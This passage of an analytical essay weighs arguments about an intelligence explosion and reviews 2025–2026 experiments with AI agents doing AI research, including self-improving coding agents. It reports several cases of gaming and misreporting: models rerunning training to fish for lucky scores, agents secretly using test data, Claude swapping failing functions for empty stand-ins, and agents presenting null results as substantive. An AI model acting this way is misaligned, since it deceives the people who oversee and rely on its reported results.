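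Yudkowsky's answer, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), appeared on the website of his institute, MIRI, more than three years before Chiang's essay, but much of it applies to Chiang too. Yudkowsky took Chollet to be assuming that no single system can get much further on a problem than the whole of civilisation has. Go is a counterexample. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many centuries, through game records and teaching, and no human could have reinvented it alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it was better than any human.

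Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games in a few days and the winner is always clear. AI research offers no feedback as quick or as clear. AlphaGo Zero was also a product of civilisation in Chollet's sense, since DeepMind's engineers designed it using decades of other people's research. It shows that one system can overtake everything people know about a subject, but only in a subject where practice is very fast and easy.

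Yudkowsky's other example was a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated in an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that many small minds don't add up to one large one, and blamed the slowness of human speech. The game counts against Chiang's view that the more people work on a problem, the better. It also weakens the case for expecting great things from a million copies, unless the copies communicate much better than people do, as Yudkowsky thought they would.

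In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding makes a case much like Chollet's. Computers already do calculations that no human could do, and engineers in nearly every field depend on them to design new tools, including new computers. He argues that superhuman abilities have therefore been helping to build superhuman abilities for a long time, and that this has produced continued growth without an abrupt explosion. Yudkowsky also answered this kind of argument, writing that a nuclear weapon is a feedback loop too, and that it isn't safe to stand next to one just because feedback loops are common. Some feedback loops are much faster than others, and neither he nor Vinding had measured how fast machines would improve machines.

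### Ideas get harder to find

In the 2020s, philosophers and economists turned this into a dispute about growth rates. The philosopher David Thorstad set out the sceptical side in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper down and harder to fool. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, but chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry spent vastly more on research.

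Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because they too would make the easy discoveries first and be left with the harder ones. This would hold even though machines may be better at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, whose growth is one reason research gets harder for people. He adds that the slowest part of a process limits its speed. If experiments take up a tenth of a research project's time and AI reduces the rest to nothing, the project goes only ten times faster.

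He also warns against extrapolating from a period of fast growth. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

But harder problems don't by themselves stop an explosion, because the number of researchers grows too. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Ideas then get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two AIs need three months and progress slows. If it takes only three, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up.

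They measure the balance with a number, r, which is how many times AI software efficiency doubles when the total research effort, counted from the beginning of the field, doubles once. (They count a more capable system as more efficient if it gets more research out of the same chips.) Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. Then:

1. To double efficiency again, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
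2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did.
3. The AI workforce is now twice as productive, which halves the time needed.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | about 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
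| 1.2 | 10.7 months | about 6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Physical limits would stop the process first, and Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero.

The starting speed also matters, because even a process that will eventually slow down could be alarming early on. If the first doubling takes one month and r is only 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress slows.

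Thorstad's example of computer chips looks different when measured by r. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for recent AI chips. These figures may be too high, but they suggest that r can be far above 1 even in a field where each researcher achieves less and less. Thorstad's stronger point is that r would have to stay above 1 while AI improved by many orders of magnitude, and past data can't show that it would.

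For AI software, r is very uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson thought that such figures left out a good deal of progress and raised their guess to between 1 and 4, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data came from years when researchers' compute was growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives estimates on both sides of 1 and warns that the data on research effort and results are poor.

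### Copies still need computers

The cut is large because AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and a company that copies its researchers doesn't get more chips for them to use. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary access to computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That would still be a large speedup, but he had no data to support the number.

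In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well extra thinking can substitute for compute in AI research. In their baseline model it substitutes well, so an explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading developers need, it hardly substitutes, so adding AI researchers without adding compute would help very little. The data were too limited to settle which model is right.

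Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. All this is plausible, though small experiments may stop being informative as the best systems pull further ahead of those that take little compute to train.

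Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most recent attempt to combine these ideas, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or compute. This depends on how much easier or harder past discoveries make the next one, and on how much the better AI resulting from those discoveries adds to research. They too think Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

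Their threshold uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual gain at roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. By this calculation AI progress isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

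## AI systems doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

### Programs that improve programs

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on its use in mathematics, compares the process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs that all attempt the same task. A language model changes some of the better ones, a separate program, usually supplied by the user, scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

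DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to propose changes to code, and DeepMind applied it to the code that trains Gemini. It made an important piece of that code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. So an AI system did make its successor faster to train. But the Gemini models stayed the same throughout the search, and people chose the task and defined what counted as better. A 1 percent reduction also does very little for the next round. Developers can use the saved time to train a slightly larger model, but there is little reason to expect that model to find much bigger improvements.

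The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the same month, comes closer to the program that Chiang said nobody had, one that gets better at improving itself. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody managed to build one, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. It then repeats these steps:

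1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier ones.
2. Have that agent edit its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works, and start again.

The best score by a Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix reported bugs in real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system also did significantly better than a version without self-improvement. This is direct evidence, on a small scale, that a program can become better at improving itself. Unlike CompilerTwo, these agents write new source code in every round.

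But the agents couldn't change the language model inside them, or the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. A later system called Hyperagents made the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). But the model probably matters more. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that a year of ordinary model development added more than the agents had gained by editing themselves. Companies with thousands of staff and enormous amounts of compute built the better models.

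### Writing code in quantity

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tried AI agents on Chiang's own example, a compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), he reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the C programming language from scratch in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines long, can build a working copy of the Linux operating system, and passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a functional compiler.

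GCC, a free compiler that programmers have been improving since the 1980s, is still much better. Even with every optimisation switched on, Claude's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation switched off. Claude's compiler also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix such faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he called it a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might write.

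So the agents did competent work, but they haven't advanced compiler design. Their compiler also couldn't go through Chiang's bootstrapping steps. It compiles C, but the agents wrote it in Rust, so it can't compile its own source code.

Carlini's account also supports some of what Chiang says about numbers. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests, because each could work on a different one. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Having 16 agents didn't help until Carlini divided the work by having GCC compile most of Linux and giving Claude's compiler only some of the files, so that different agents could look for different bugs.

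The port of Bun was much larger. Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the work took 11 days. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

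The Bun port produced nearly 49,000 lines a day, with as many as 64 copies of Claude working at once. That is about half the 100,000 lines a day that Chiang's imaginary programmer would write at a hundred times human speed, so Chiang's figure no longer looks far-fetched.

But the port also supports Chiang's point that writing a lot of code is not the same as making a breakthrough. Bun's design already existed. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that changed as little as possible, and he had a test suite with a million checks to show whether the new version behaved like the old one. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. For example, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced the functions that wouldn't with empty stand-ins.

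Claude Code, the tool through which many programmers use Claude, has run on the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found convincing signs of the new version in his own copy. Claude has therefore rewritten some of the software that Claude Code runs on. The port did not make Claude better at porting software, and its effect on Claude Code was modest. Claude Code starts 10 percent faster on Linux, and Sumner wrote that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

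### Finding new ideas

Chiang doubted that an average programmer would make a breakthrough in AI research, however long they worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

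The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantive result. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of trying something else. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

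Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft either, in dozens of rounds. Like Chiang's programmer, these agents were not held back by a lack of time.

A much better result for AI came a month later. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and making things up. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents could see one another's methods and scores and build on what had worked. A method failed if it made the model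 noticeably worse at general tasks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had never seen. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

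The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't run experiments or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. People also chose the problems and built the tests. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents weren't short of reasonable ideas for this kind of work.

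The experiment also gives some evidence about whether many copies of one AI would think alike. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families and found that their variety stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while the scores kept rising. Wider searches were not associated with better results. Variety may matter more on problems where nobody knows which families of methods to try.

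In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the same ten problems. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than the work on small models, because one of Anthropic's models was improving another, but the training improved Opus's behavior rather than its ability to do research.

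In October Epoch AI ran a harder test of invention, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training so much that Epoch cut the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

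Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their records show that they recognised what they were doing. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably come across SDPO in training still couldn't match it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult for them too. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

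### Why a clear score helps

The agents in Chen's experiment could try an idea cheaply and find out within about an hour whether it worked. This makes up for a lot of bad ideas. Suppose each proposal has only a 1 percent chance of beating the best human idea. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 150 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

or almost four in five. Real attempts build on one another, so the exact figure means little, but a researcher who is usually wrong can still do very well if a computer picks out the exceptions. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine work in the same way. The agents in Kirgis's study had no such score. They had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was worth running and whether its result meant anything, and they judged badly.

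A score isn't enough, since Epoch's agents also had one. But Epoch's agents were competing with finished research, while Chen's were competing with ideas that people had written down in a day and never tested. Scores also give agents an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, and others secretly used the test data.

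Mathematical proofs are also easy to check by computer, and in October 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose models proved major open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence against Chiang's doubts that a general program could be good at difficult specialised work or make a breakthrough. Fewer questions in AI research have such definite answers, and it is unclear whether an intelligence explosion requires progress on questions without them. If small, measurable improvements can keep adding up, agents might make a lot of progress without a brilliant idea. Such agents are well suited to finding the small insights that Hanson thought most tools need.

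### How much faster AI research has become

Experiments like these can't show how much AI helps a company's actual research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks trying to measure this at Anthropic. Its staff looked at internal test results and at compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. In November 2026 they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speedup. On that estimate, the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

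The figure of two is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the main conclusion.

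If METR is roughly right, AI already makes AI research faster at one leading company. Chiang's essay gives little reason to expect this so soon, though it is compatible with his view that people use tools to invent better tools. The speedup is also well short of an explosion. A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the first of several that come closer and closer together. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

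### Forecasts for the next few years

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, estimated at least a 60 percent chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. He said most people he meets at the leading AI companies now write all their code through AI systems, and increasingly have AI test and check it. He thinks this has already automated a major part of AI research.

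This is good evidence about engineering, but the forecast also requires AI to choose the questions and recognise the answers. In a reply to a reader of Import AI, Clark acknowledged little evidence of AI having the big insights that change a field. He thought such insights were fairly rare, and that even without them AI would produce faster and more efficient companies. That prediction is reasonable, but much weaker than the forecast that AI will do research without people.

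Clark's company, Anthropic, has an obvious interest in the subject, and in June it published a post called "When AI Builds Itself". OpenAI also advertised progress, announcing in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page technical document for the new models. In a post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they argue that people have come to expect recursive self-improvement soon because most tests cover narrow tasks that a computer can mark. Their study supports this criticism, but it used models that several newer ones have since overtaken, so it doesn't show how long the gap will last.

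### Chiang's later essays

Chiang's later essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, published in The New Yorker in February 2023, bears on whether models can improve their successors. He compared a language model to a compressed image that keeps only an approximation of the original. He argued that training a new model on an old one's output would make the picture blurrier, like photocopying a photocopy, and predicted that OpenAI would try to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. He also proposed judging a model's quality by whether its makers would be willing to train the next model on its output.

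By 2026 developers had made some progress towards passing that test. SDPO improves a model using the model's own attempts, which should only make it worse under a strict reading of the photocopy comparison. But the comparison leaves out that developers can check the copies. If they can tell good attempts from bad ones, a model can learn from its own work without losing quality. This again works better in subjects with clear answers.

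In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), also in The New Yorker, Chiang borrowed Chollet's distinction between skill, which is how well someone performs a task, and intelligence, which is how efficiently they acquire new skills. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, so Chiang considered it highly skilled but not very intelligent. He could say the same of agents that need 150 attempts to find a good method. But machines that were merely skilled at AI research could still speed it up if attempts were cheap enough. Neither essay discusses the intelligence explosion, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind about it.
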